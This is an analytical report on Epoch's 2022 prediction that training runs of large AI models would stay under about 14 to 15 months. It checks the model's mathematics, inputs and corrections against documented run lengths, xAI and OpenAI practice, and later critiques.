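# Epoch's 2022 limit on the length of AI training runs, checked against later practice

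## What Epoch predicted and how the limit is calculated

Developers train a large AI model by running data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months, and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. On 17 August 2022 Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI and is now called Epoch AI, published *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). It predicted that training runs of large models would probably last less than 14 to 15 months, because a developer who trained for longer would lose to a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms.

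A training run here means one continuous effort to train a model's weights, measured in wall-clock time from start to finish. It usually starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Pretraining produces a base model, from which a developer may make several released models. Post-training then trains the same weights further to shape the model's behaviour and skills, including through reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Sevilla and colleagues discussed only wall-clock time and did not distinguish between these stages.

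Run length matters because training a model for longer puts more computation into it. Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Epoch AI later estimated that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, their speed by 1.41 and training time by 1.53, so longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute, as Epoch AI pointed out in a follow-up on the longest training run.

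Longer runs also give outsiders more time to inspect a model before its developer finishes it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the rules for general-purpose AI, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of it becoming clear that the model will do so. Oversight can therefore begin while a run is under way. Two weeks is about 15% of a three-month run and 3% of a run at Epoch's limit. If the limit holds, regulators have less reason to fear a model trained in secret for several years, since newer and cheaper runs would have overtaken it.

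### The trade-off

The model in the article concerns a developer who has a fixed budget, must finish by a deadline T, and has to choose a starting date S. Waiting has a benefit, because chips improve. Hardware price-performance, meaning how much computation per unit of time a dollar of chips buys, grows exponentially: H(S) = H₀·e^(gS). Here g is the growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so that something which triples every year has g = 1.10. Waiting also has a cost, because the chips then have less time to work. For each dollar, a developer who buys chips at S and trains until T gets this many operations:

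H(S) × (T − S)

The derivative with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g. The optimal run length is therefore 1/g. It depends only on the rate of improvement, not on the deadline, the size of the budget or the starting price of chips.

At g = 0.822, the rate behind the headline figure, delaying the start by a month makes each month of the run about 7% more productive. With 30 months left, the delay uses up only about 3% of the remaining time, so waiting increases the run's total output. With six months left, it uses up 17%, and the developer should have started much earlier. The gain and the loss are equal when 14.6 months remain.

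The idea is older than large AI models. A playful paper from December 1999 by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when a scientist should delay a calculation to use a faster computer. It assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take less than 26 months on today's machine then finishes soonest if it starts today, while a bigger job should wait until a new machine can do it in 26 months. A job of 41.2 months ends 3.25 months earlier if the scientist waits a year before starting. The 26 months are again 1/g, although Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the size of the job and calculated how soon it could end, whereas Epoch fixed the end date and calculated how big the job could be. *Simulations* (2012) presents the same calculation as a race between a group that starts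 at once and a group that waits for a faster computer, with a threshold of 2.17 years. Epoch's prediction also depends on this kind of competition.

### The 2022 inputs

For hardware, Epoch used a growth rate of 0.281, or about 32% a year. The rate comes from a 2022 study for Epoch AI in which Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. They found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the processors that machine-learning researchers typically used and 2.95 years for the top processors of each month. Using either of those rates instead changes the 14.6-month limit by only about one month.

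Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. When algorithms are improving, a developer wants to maximise effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Epoch took its rate of algorithmic progress from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. The natural logarithm of 44, divided by seven years, is 0.541. This is two-thirds of the combined rate of 0.822, so Epoch's headline result depends mainly on a single measurement from image classification.

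The measured gain also depends on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown noted that the gain would have been 30-fold if its makers had stopped there. With that figure, the limit would be nearly 16 months. Sevilla and colleagues called algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model. They suspected that some kinds of improvement had been faster than the image data implied, which would instead shorten the optimal run.

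Epoch estimated the growth of training budgets by subtracting the contribution of hardware from the growth of training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) had found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that training compute was doubling about every six months. Epoch's article gives a doubling time of 6.3 months and a growth rate of 1.31. Subtracting 0.281 for hardware leaves 1.03, which means that spending on a run grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. This remainder also includes any growth in run length, which Epoch acknowledges in a footnote but treats as quite small. The effect was probably not small, because training time grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year according to a later estimate, so 1.03 is probably too high for budgets alone.

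### Five answers from one model

When several things improve at once, their growth rates add up, and the optimal length is one divided by the sum. That holds as long as the developer buys all the chips at the start. It changes with hardware swapping, which means adding or replacing chips while a run is under way. The article gives these results:

| What improves over time | Hardware swapping | Combined growth rate | Optimal run length |
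|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 0.281 (budgets drop out) | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | No | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | Yes | No simple sum | 10.2 months |

The headline limit of 14 to 15 months is the 1.2-year result for the scenario in which hardware and algorithms improve but the budget stays the same. Epoch AI used the same scenario when it recalculated the limit in 2025 and got 8.6 months.

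Budgets don't appear in the second row because a developer who can swap hardware has no reason to wait for more money. Without swapping, a developer who starts in January can spend only January's budget, while one who starts in June has more. With swapping, the January developer spends new money on new chips as it arrives, so by June both have had the same funds and the early starter has already done five months of training. In the algebra, the gain from waiting for a larger opening budget exactly equals the compute lost because the same money no longer buys chips during the run, which leaves the condition for hardware alone.

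Algorithms are different. The developer can add chips halfway through, but the article assumes that the training recipe is more or less fixed at the start. An early starter is then stuck with an old recipe, and the old recipe also governs what the newer chips do. With h, b and a for the growth rates of hardware, budgets and algorithms, the optimal length L in the last row solves

hL × [1 + a/(h + b)] + [ab/(h + b)²] × [e^((h + b)L) − 1] = 1

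which gives 10.2 months for the 2022 inputs. One might have expected 14.6 months here, on the reasoning that swapping cancels budgets and leaves hardware and algorithms. The true answer is shorter because a rising budget makes the recipe more valuable. In a 10.2-month run under these assumptions, about 40% of the compute comes from chips bought after the start. A short delay loses none of that compute, apart from the little that arrives during the delay itself, and improves the algorithms that all of it will use.

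Sevilla and colleagues thought that even these lengths were probably too long. Progress is uneven in practice, and a developer who is unsure about the future has reason to avoid tying up money in one long project. Chips also break, and bugs force developers to throw away half-finished runs. The engineers who trained Meta's OPT model, for example, could not keep a cluster of 128 machines going for more than a day or two at a time. A developer who rents a small part of the available chips does best to wait until just before the deadline and then rent many for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues did not expect their formula to apply to this case, and they left it aside because they were interested in the largest models.

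### How much a developer loses by missing the optimum

The article gives the best run length in each scenario but not the price of missing it. That price follows from the same model. A run of length L that ends at the deadline yields effective compute in proportion to L·e^(−gL). Dividing this by its value at the optimal length, 1/g, gives the relative yield:

gL × e^(1 − gL)

The table below shows the results for the headline case, with g = 0.822. The last column gives the budget a developer would need to match a rival whose run had the optimal length.

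| Run length | Share of the best attainable effective compute | Budget needed to match the optimal run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 74% | 1.35 times |
| 12 months | 98% | 1.02 times |
| 14.6 months | 100% | 1 |
| 18 months | 98% | 1.02 times |
| 2 years | 86% | 1.16 times |
| 3 years | 57% | 1.76 times |

The limit is soft, since any run between about 9 and 22 months yields at least 90% of the maximum. A developer who trains for 18 months loses only 2%, which seems too small a gap to get anyone outcompeted. A two-year run yields more than a six-month run with the same deadline and budget, so in this scenario the model implies that developers have more reason to avoid very short runs than moderately long ones. The penalty for long runs grows with the rate of progress. At 1.85, the rate for all three factors without swapping, a two-year run yields only about a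 quarter of the maximum.

### Corrections to the article

Epoch has revised the page three times, so figures quoted from it may differ by version. On 22 September 2022 it fixed an error in the case with hardware and rising budgets. On 28 June 2023 it corrected the result for the case with all three factors and no swapping from 2.5 months to 6.5 months, because the calculation had used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for the growth of budgets. On 18 May 2026 it added the 10.2-month case, which Sebastian DeLorenzo had worked out.

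The table on the page is up to date, but some of the text around it is not. The introduction still puts the optimum at under three months for developers who cannot upgrade their hardware, and the conclusion still gives a range starting at 2.5 months. Both figures come from the mistaken 3.84. The page also still gives 1.2 years for developers who can upgrade, although the case added in 2026 lowers that to 10.2 months when all three factors grow. This is consistent with the headline, since a run that should last 10.2 months also lasts less than 14 or 15, but it makes the headline looser than the article's most complete calculation. The closing statement is looser still, since Epoch doubted only that a notable model would come from a run of over four years, at least where researchers were trying to get the most compute per dollar.

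### Two claims to test

The forecast that runs will "likely" stay under 14 to 15 months is easy to check in principle, given the start and end dates of large runs. A few clear cases above the limit would count heavily against it, though a single exception would be consistent with it.

Sevilla and colleagues also predicted that, in any quarter, the model trained with the most compute would come from the lab whose run length was nearest the optimum. This was their answer to the objection that developers seldom work to a fixed deadline. Many labs start runs at different times, and even if none of them plans its run length, those that happen to land near the optimum will train with the most compute. Critics have since questioned whether labs face the trade-off in this form.

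Evidence can support the forecast about the limit without supporting the prediction about winners. If every lab trained for three months, no run would break the limit, but every lab would get less than half of the effective compute it could have had by its deadline, and something other than Epoch's trade-off would have to explain why runs were so short. The prediction about winners would be supported if the most compute-intensive models came from runs nearer the optimum than those of their rivals. Differences in budget complicate that test, because a lab with two and a half times its rival's budget can train for three months and still get more effective compute. The test also depends on the scenario, because the 2022 inputs put the optimum at 6.5, 10.2 or 14.6 months, depending on whether budgets grow and whether labs can add chips during a run.

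## How long frontier training runs have lasted

The longest well-documented training run of a major AI model took just under ten months, and runs for the largest models have mostly taken about three months. Both figures depend on what counts as a run, and for some models a different definition changes the length by a factor of two or more.

### Counting rules

Calendar time and computing time can differ a lot, because breakdowns interrupt runs and engineers sometimes go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights and repeat the work. Epoch's forecast concerns calendar time, which fits the argument behind it, because rivals' chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is idle.

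The length of a training run also depends on whether the count stops at the end of pretraining or includes post-training. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI has relied on post-training much more. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this partly to OpenAI's decision to prioritize post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. Shares of compute are only a rough guide to shares of time, since a stage that runs on few chips can take weeks without using much compute.

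The hardest choice is how to count runs when models share a base. Each released model can count as a separate run, or one run can include all training on a set of weights, from the first day of pretraining to the last update.

The main source of data on run lengths is Epoch AI's database of over 3,700 models. Epoch counts elapsed time across all phases, including post-training, but when a developer builds on a model that is already public, it leaves out the time spent on the base model. If a lab published a base model and kept improving it for two years, the database would show a series of short runs.

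### The largest runs took about three months

Epoch AI has published training times for notable models from 2010 to July 2025, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing base model. The table below lists ten of the larger models in order of publication.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
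| BLOOM | BigScience and Hugging Face | July 2022 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 117 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
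| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

Six of these models used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch lists no others of that size. Their runs lasted between 89 and 104 days and averaged 95, about a fifth of the 14.6-month limit. Compute varied far more than run length. Grok 3 used about 32 times as much compute as Mistral Large in a run two weeks shorter, so the difference must have come from the number of chips, their speed and how well xAI used them.

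The longest runs usually produced smaller models. Falcon-180B took 180 days and used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. EXAONE 4.0 took six weeks longer than Grok 3 and used less than 1% of its compute. Two more of the long runs on Epoch's list each used under 10²⁴ FLOP. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap Research, took 163 days, and Amazon's AlexaTM 20B took 120.

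Epoch's figure of 272 days for DreamerV3, a 2023 game-playing system from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, looks doubtful. Epoch lists only 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of compute for the system, which over 272 days comes to about nine trillion operations a second, a rate that a single graphics processor of the period could manage. The figure could describe one very long run on one chip or the sum of several shorter runs, so it is too uncertain to use as a calendar length. In either case, DreamerV3 used about a hundred thousand times less compute than GPT-4.

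### How reliable the figures are

Epoch does not mark which of these durations developers disclosed and which are estimates. Its database defines training time as a figure to enter "if reported", but Epoch described the durations of frontier models as estimates in its study of the longest training run. Differences of a few days between the training times of the six largest models therefore mean little. Other evidence provides a partial check on two of the ten entries.

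Grok 3's training time can be checked against the date its hardware became available. Elon Musk's company xAI brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, online around 1 September 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Musk later announced that pretraining was complete, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that it had taken place on Colossus. xAI released the model on 17 February 2025. Unless the run began on other machines, it lasted at most 169 days, which is consistent with Epoch's 90 days but also with a run of four or five months.

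The Falcon-180B entry shows how much the choice between calendar and computing time can matter. Middle East AI News' *TII announces Falcon 180B LLM* reported that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, used about seven million GPU-hours on 4,096 chips. That works out to 71 days, well under half of Epoch's 180. Like any duration calculated from chip-hours and cluster size, the 71 days are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that every chip worked the whole time. TII's own description, *Falcon-180B*, mentions "up to" 4,096 chips and a start in early 2023, and the model came out that September, which leaves room for a run of as much as eight months. Stoppages and periods on fewer chips could explain the gap.

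Most developers don't disclose how long their training runs last. Epoch has a training time for 558 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 15%, and its study of frontier language models since 2020 included only 38. Coverage has also declined. Epoch's list includes 28 models published in 2023, ten from 2024 and three from roughly the first half of 2025.

The gaps matter because they may not be random. A run enters the record only after its developer publishes the model. If a lab had been training a model for 16 months without releasing it, or had abandoned a similarly long run, that run would contradict the forecast but would not appear in the data.

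### Evidence from xAI since mid-2025

Musk's remarks about xAI's later models extend the record to the end of 2026, but they are more informative about when runs finished than about when they started.

A rough calculation suggests that training Grok 4, which followed Grok 3 in 2025, took a few months. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it, and IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, put the cluster at about 200,000 chips. Training would have taken 51 days if xAI had used all of them without a break, or 102 days if it had used half. Epoch based its estimate on public statements from xAI that it called "often vague", so the calculation can't give a more exact length.

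In late May 2026 Musk announced that xAI had finished training a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, and in July he said that one with 2 trillion would finish its initial training the following week. *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (IANS, 2026) reports that he also planned to release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. Each run could still last longer than a month, because a lab can train several models at once. Musk had said on 8 April that Colossus II, xAI's newer cluster, was training seven.

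The two largest of those seven had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, and one of them may become Grok 5. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. It was still not out on 7 December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By then, eight months had passed since Musk mentioned the two runs, but nobody outside xAI knows whether the same weights were in training all that time. The company spent six to eight months rewriting its training software, and it may have restarted the runs or finished pretraining long ago.

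On 10 November Musk suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. If xAI meets that schedule and the model comes from one of the April runs, at least nine or ten months will have passed between the start of training and release. That would be about three times as long as the runs of the six largest models in Epoch's data, but still within the limit. A run that was under way on 8 April 2026 will reach 14 months by June 2027 at the latest, so Grok 5 could become the first model from a leading lab to seriously test the forecast.

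### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The documented run that came closest to the limit took place before Epoch made its forecast. It trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The system learned through reinforcement learning, mainly by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, which is 296 days, or 9.7 months. Epoch gives the same figure. The system trained for only 180 of those days, because the team repeatedly restarted it or went back to an earlier version. Long runs generally produced smaller models, but OpenAI Five was an exception. When OpenAI published the work, the only system on Epoch's list with more training compute was DeepMind's AlphaStar, whose run had lasted 44 days.

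OpenAI kept changing the system during the run as the team found better training methods and gradually added parts of the game that it had left out at first. Valve, the game's publisher, also released new versions with different rules. Developers would normally train a new network from scratch after such changes. Berner and colleagues instead transferred the old weights to a modified network that played as well as the old one, a technique they called surgery. To enlarge a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming connections but set the outgoing ones to zero, so the new units had no effect until further training adjusted them.

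The team performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks. One of them, in August 2018, enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Another moved the system to a new version of the game eight days before it beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019.

OpenAI then trained a second system, called Rerun, which had the final code, network design and game version from the start. Training it took about two months, from 18 May to 12 July 2019. OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute by the time it beat the champions (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), while Rerun used 150. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when the team stopped it.

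Rerun started later than OpenAI Five, with a better training recipe, and beat it after a shorter run. The algorithmic half of Epoch's forecast relies on this mechanism. Rerun needed a fifth of the compute less than a year after OpenAI Five had started, a much larger gain than Epoch's 2022 rate of algorithmic progress, which was 1.7 times a year. Part of the saving came from not having to train on versions of the game that Valve later replaced.

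The comparison also differs from Epoch's model because Rerun finished almost three months after OpenAI Five, while Epoch compared runs with the same deadline. More importantly, OpenAI could write the final code only because of what the team had learned while training OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues say it would have been impossible to begin with a run like Rerun. A rival could have overtaken OpenAI Five this way only by learning the same lessons elsewhere or getting them from OpenAI.

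Surgery also complicates Epoch's assumption that a developer is largely stuck with the recipe it starts with, because it let OpenAI update the recipe during a run. Berner and colleagues roughly estimated that training a new system for two months after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months, whereas the project took ten. The drawback was that the modified system levelled off at a lower skill than the one OpenAI trained from scratch.

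Surgery even made the length of the run partly a matter of convention. Berner and colleagues point out that after five months of training on an old version of the game, they could have either restarted or used surgery to continue the run. The total computation would have been the same, but the usual way of counting leaves out everything before a restart.

### When developers reuse a base model

Language-model developers face the same question when they build successive releases on one base model. According to Kourabi and Patel, who are outside analysts, OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months all of its gains came from post-training. Other observers suspect that OpenAI switched base models during that time. If Kourabi and Patel are right, OpenAI worked with the same base model for longer than Epoch's limit, even without counting the original pretraining.

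That doesn't mean any one set of weights was in training for 18 months. OpenAI may have gone back to a copy of the original base for each new model. The weights of GPT-5 would then have gone through one period of pretraining and one of post-training, with a long gap between them. Or OpenAI may have trained each model from the one before, in which case the total for GPT-5's weights includes the training periods of the earlier models. Kourabi and Patel's claim is compatible with either.

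Other labs seem to have relied less on old base models. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs, and that OpenAI had pretraining problems that it has since fixed. xAI had Grok 4.5 in private testing by late June 2026, about a month after Musk announced that its base model was complete. Reinforcement learning was still improving the model then, but xAI was already training the larger base model for Grok 4.6.

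A reader commented on the 2022 article after Sevilla and colleagues posted a version on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that if runs take months, developers will have strong incentives to reuse models they have already trained, and could move partly trained models to new hardware.

The article gives some support to counting all of this as one run, because Sevilla and colleagues treated a run with hardware swapping as a single run even if the developer had to stop and resume it. Counted that way, 18 months of successive training on the same weights would exceed the limit. But their reason for expecting a limit weighs against counting it as one run, since a developer who post-trains an old base with new methods has replaced part of the old recipe and releases models along the way instead of waiting for one distant deadline.

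The second reading fits the 2022 argument better, so reuse at OpenAI does not refute the forecast. But reuse makes the forecast less reassuring for regulators who worry about long secret projects, because a lab could keep a base model private and improve it for well over 15 months, with each stage still counting as a run within the limit.

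## Whether laboratories choose run length for the reason Epoch gave

No known training run has passed Epoch's limit of 14 to 15 months, but this is only weak evidence for the argument behind the limit. A lab that trains for three months because it wants to release a product by autumn fits the forecast as well as one that weighs better chips against lost training time. If developers face the trade-off that Sevilla and colleagues described, they should tend to start runs on new chips, and those who choose longer runs should have to use older ones.

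### A test from 2023

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023) checked both implications. Its author spent about 50 hours on it during a mentorship programme between Epoch researchers and students from the Harvard AI Safety Team. The author merged several Epoch datasets into a list of 746 training runs but could use only 95, mostly because the data did not include the length of the others.

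The study first compared the longest run on the list with four versions of Epoch's limit. It used a newer estimate of algorithmic progress than the 2022 article, which lowered two of them. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or 180 days, and broke only the tightest limit. That run was almost certainly OpenAI Five, and counting its 296 calendar days instead changes the result:

| What improves over time | Limit in the 2023 study | Run of 180 days (5.9 months) | Run of 296 days (9.7 months) |
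|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 42.6 months | Within | Within |
| Hardware and algorithms | 9.96 months | Within | Within by about a week |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.12 months | Within | Over |
| Hardware, budgets and algorithms | 5.4 months | Over | Over |

The study's rival estimate, a soft ceiling of about six months for runs before 2030, is based on the same run. The author also extrapolated from the longest run of each year and got 6.6 months for 2030, but warned against taking the figure too seriously. If the estimate is based on OpenAI Five, a ceiling in calendar time should start at nearly ten months.

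The tests of the mechanism were less favorable to Epoch. The average run used a chip released 2.54 years earlier, which roughly halved the computation each dollar bought. Among runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years. Developers who trained for longer did not use worse chips than others in the same year, except in 2016, for which there were only four runs. Longer runs also delivered much more computation per dollar, even among those of over 100 hours (R² = 0.85), so developers could apparently have bought more computation per dollar by training for even longer.

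People from EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, told the author that researchers don't plan run lengths around progress in hardware and software because that progress is too hard to predict. Many of the researchers the author emailed did not reply, and many who did could not share details. The author was more than 95% confident that Epoch's model misdescribes past decisions about run length, and 85% confident that it would also misdescribe future ones.

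The data alone don't justify that much confidence. At Epoch's 2022 rate, a six-month wait improves chips by only about 15%, and differences in chip age between developers could easily hide an effect of that size. The link between run length and computation per dollar follows almost entirely from how the study calculated cost. The author counted the full price of the chips against a single run, so a run twice as long on the same chips gets twice as much computation per dollar. The author admitted that this result was not surprising.

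The sample is also a poor match for the forecast, because Epoch's forecast was about the largest models and few runs in the sample came close to that scale. The sample covers roughly 2013 to 2022, and its cut-off for larger runs is 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200,000 times less than GPT-4 used. The cost tests leave out every run on Google's own chips, because Google rents them out rather than selling them.

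The finding about old chips holds up better, because later data on large models support it. Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest by compute when they were released, and at the five chip designs since Nvidia's V100 that such models no longer use. The last such model trained on each design came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release (range 2.3 to 4.5). These figures describe a chip's last use, not its typical age, but they show that leading developers keep training on chips long after better ones are on sale.

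### Objections to the assumptions

According to the 2023 study, chips improve in steps, with new ones arriving every one to two years, so a developer who delays a run by a month usually gets the same chip and loses a month. Sevilla and colleagues had expected these steps to shift the optimal run length by a few months at most, and Epoch AI maintained in 2025 that the steps would not substantially change its conclusions.

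A simple version of the model gives a larger shift. It assumes that a new generation of chips arrives every two years and raises price-performance by 75% at once, which averages out to the 2022 rate, while algorithms improve smoothly. The best run then lasts from 6 to 22 months, depending on how long before the deadline the newest chips came out. But a developer who kept every run to 14.6 months would still get at least about 93% of the attainable effective compute, so stepwise hardware improvement gives developers little reason to exceed the limit.

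In Epoch's model, a developer buys chips for one run and gets nothing from them afterwards. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that three companies spent most of their research and development compute budgets on other work. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on this compute in 2024, so it could have done that year's final runs in about five weeks if it had used all its research chips for them. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, although MiniMax's would drop to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is uncertain.

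Because chips remain useful after a run, a developer can buy or reassign many of them shortly before a deadline without wasting money, which favours shorter runs than Epoch calculated. But a developer who already owns the chips doesn't get better hardware by waiting, only better algorithms. If only algorithms improve, at the 2022 rate, the limit rises from 14.6 to 22 months.

Renting takes the first effect to its extreme, because a developer who rents does best to train briefly on many chips just before the deadline. This is unrealistic at the largest scale, partly because no training method can use an unlimited number of chips efficiently and partly because too few chips are available to rent. In Filan's interview *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla said that Nvidia had been unable to meet demand for its H100 chips. Renting should matter more for smaller developers, yet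 their runs were often the longest, which is more consistent with having a fixed allocation of chips than with being able to rent as many as they like.

### Upgrading a run midway

The strongest objection to the limit is that developers can change their hardware and methods during a run. Epoch AI partly accepted this in 2025, writing that developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort. For that reason, it gave less weight to growing budgets. It still held that hardware progress matters, because a developer who buys chips today gives up the chance to buy better ones later.

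Changing the hardware or the training recipe midway through a run has drawbacks, which Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, described in a comment on the original article. New chips differ from old ones in memory, connection speed and the number formats they process fastest. Each difference changes the best shape for a network, so an old model leaves part of a new chip's capacity unused. Switching to a less precise number format can make training unstable, and changing the procedure that updates the weights may do lasting harm that nobody notices. Branwen's most dramatic example was OpenAI's Rerun.

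How much a lab gains by starting again instead of upgrading an old model depends on where progress comes from. If the gains come mostly from better data while chips change little, Branwen thought a lab could probably keep upgrading one model indefinitely, since a fresh start might save only about a third of the compute. A radically different network would make the old weights useless. Branwen also expected restarts to bunch the gains together, because a lab that restarts to use new hardware will adopt all the new methods at the same time.

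The 2022 model can show how much is at stake. Suppose a developer could adopt every new method at once and for free, and that each improvement helped only the training still to come. With h and a for the growth rates of hardware and algorithms, the optimal length L then solves

e^(aL) = 1 + a/h

which gives about 24 months with the 2022 inputs. If only half of the improvements could be added midway, the answer would be about 18 months. A developer who could add all of them and already owned its chips would face no limit at all from Epoch's argument, since it would gain nothing by waiting. The limit therefore depends heavily on how much of algorithmic progress requires a fresh start, which nobody has measured for large language models.

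### Whether competition enforces the limit

Few developers work to a fixed deadline, so Sevilla and colleagues relied on competition to favour efficient run lengths. Sevilla told Filan that people who started in the last year of a ten-year run would completely outclass it. He compared this to the sequencing of the human genome, where he said a later project with better technology beat one that had been going for years. The history supports Epoch's argument less than he suggested. The public genome project, which started first, changed its approach and sped up after its private rival appeared, and the two had first drafts at about the same time.

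Competition also selects for good run lengths only if the developer with the most compute tends to win. Recent models cast doubt on that. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI judged its very large GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The article also reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. And since a moderately long run loses so little effective compute in Epoch's headline case, differences in budget or in the quality of the training recipe would easily outweigh the loss.

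Sevilla later gave up part of the original account in a comment on the 2023 study. The comment dates from 2024 or 2025, since it mentions the training of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and appears in a copy of the page stored in November 2025. As far as Sevilla understood, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by delaying a release. Runs had been getting about 30% longer each year, and at that rate they would grow from 90 days to about nine months by the end of the decade. Sevilla still expected an upper bound of about a year to be "roughly binding" while hardware and algorithms kept improving as fast as they had. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) also treats runs of over a year as unlikely under current conditions.

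Epoch's limit may hold even if it isn't the reason developers stop their runs when they do. If commercial pressure stops most runs after a few months, the limit has had little effect so far. It would matter more to a developer with no customers to lose, such as a government programme, because later runs with better chips and algorithms would overtake that developer's run too.

### Why the largest runs took about three months

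Many explanations for short runs explain only why compute is limited. A developer can get the same amount of compute from 100,000 chips in three months as from 50,000 in six. A good explanation has to show why a developer would choose the shorter run on more chips.

Diminishing returns alone don't limit run length. In late 2024 news outlets reported that AI companies were no longer getting enough out of larger pretraining runs, and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm it. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed, and Transformer argues that the slowdown was temporary. Even if returns were falling, a lab could have used fewer chips without shortening its runs. Run length also barely changed among the largest models while their compute grew many times over.

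The claim that other work needs the chips has the same problem, although there is good evidence that other work does need them. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for answering users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. Post-training offered similar gains with much less compute. In 2026 the commentator Nesov wrote in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that he expected OpenAI to keep improving GPT-5.5 for months through more reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model. All this helps explain why OpenAI held back from a giant pretraining run, but not why a run that did go ahead should last three months rather than six months on half as many chips.

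Hardware failures are a burden, but they are a reason to prefer smaller clusters, not shorter runs. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) planned to spend about an hour on keeping a run going to the end, including saved copies and automatic restarts, and half an hour on getting one started. But doubling the number of chips to halve the length of a run leaves the expected number of chip failures about the same, and each failure can then hold up twice as many chips. With regular saving, a crash also loses only the work done since the last copy.

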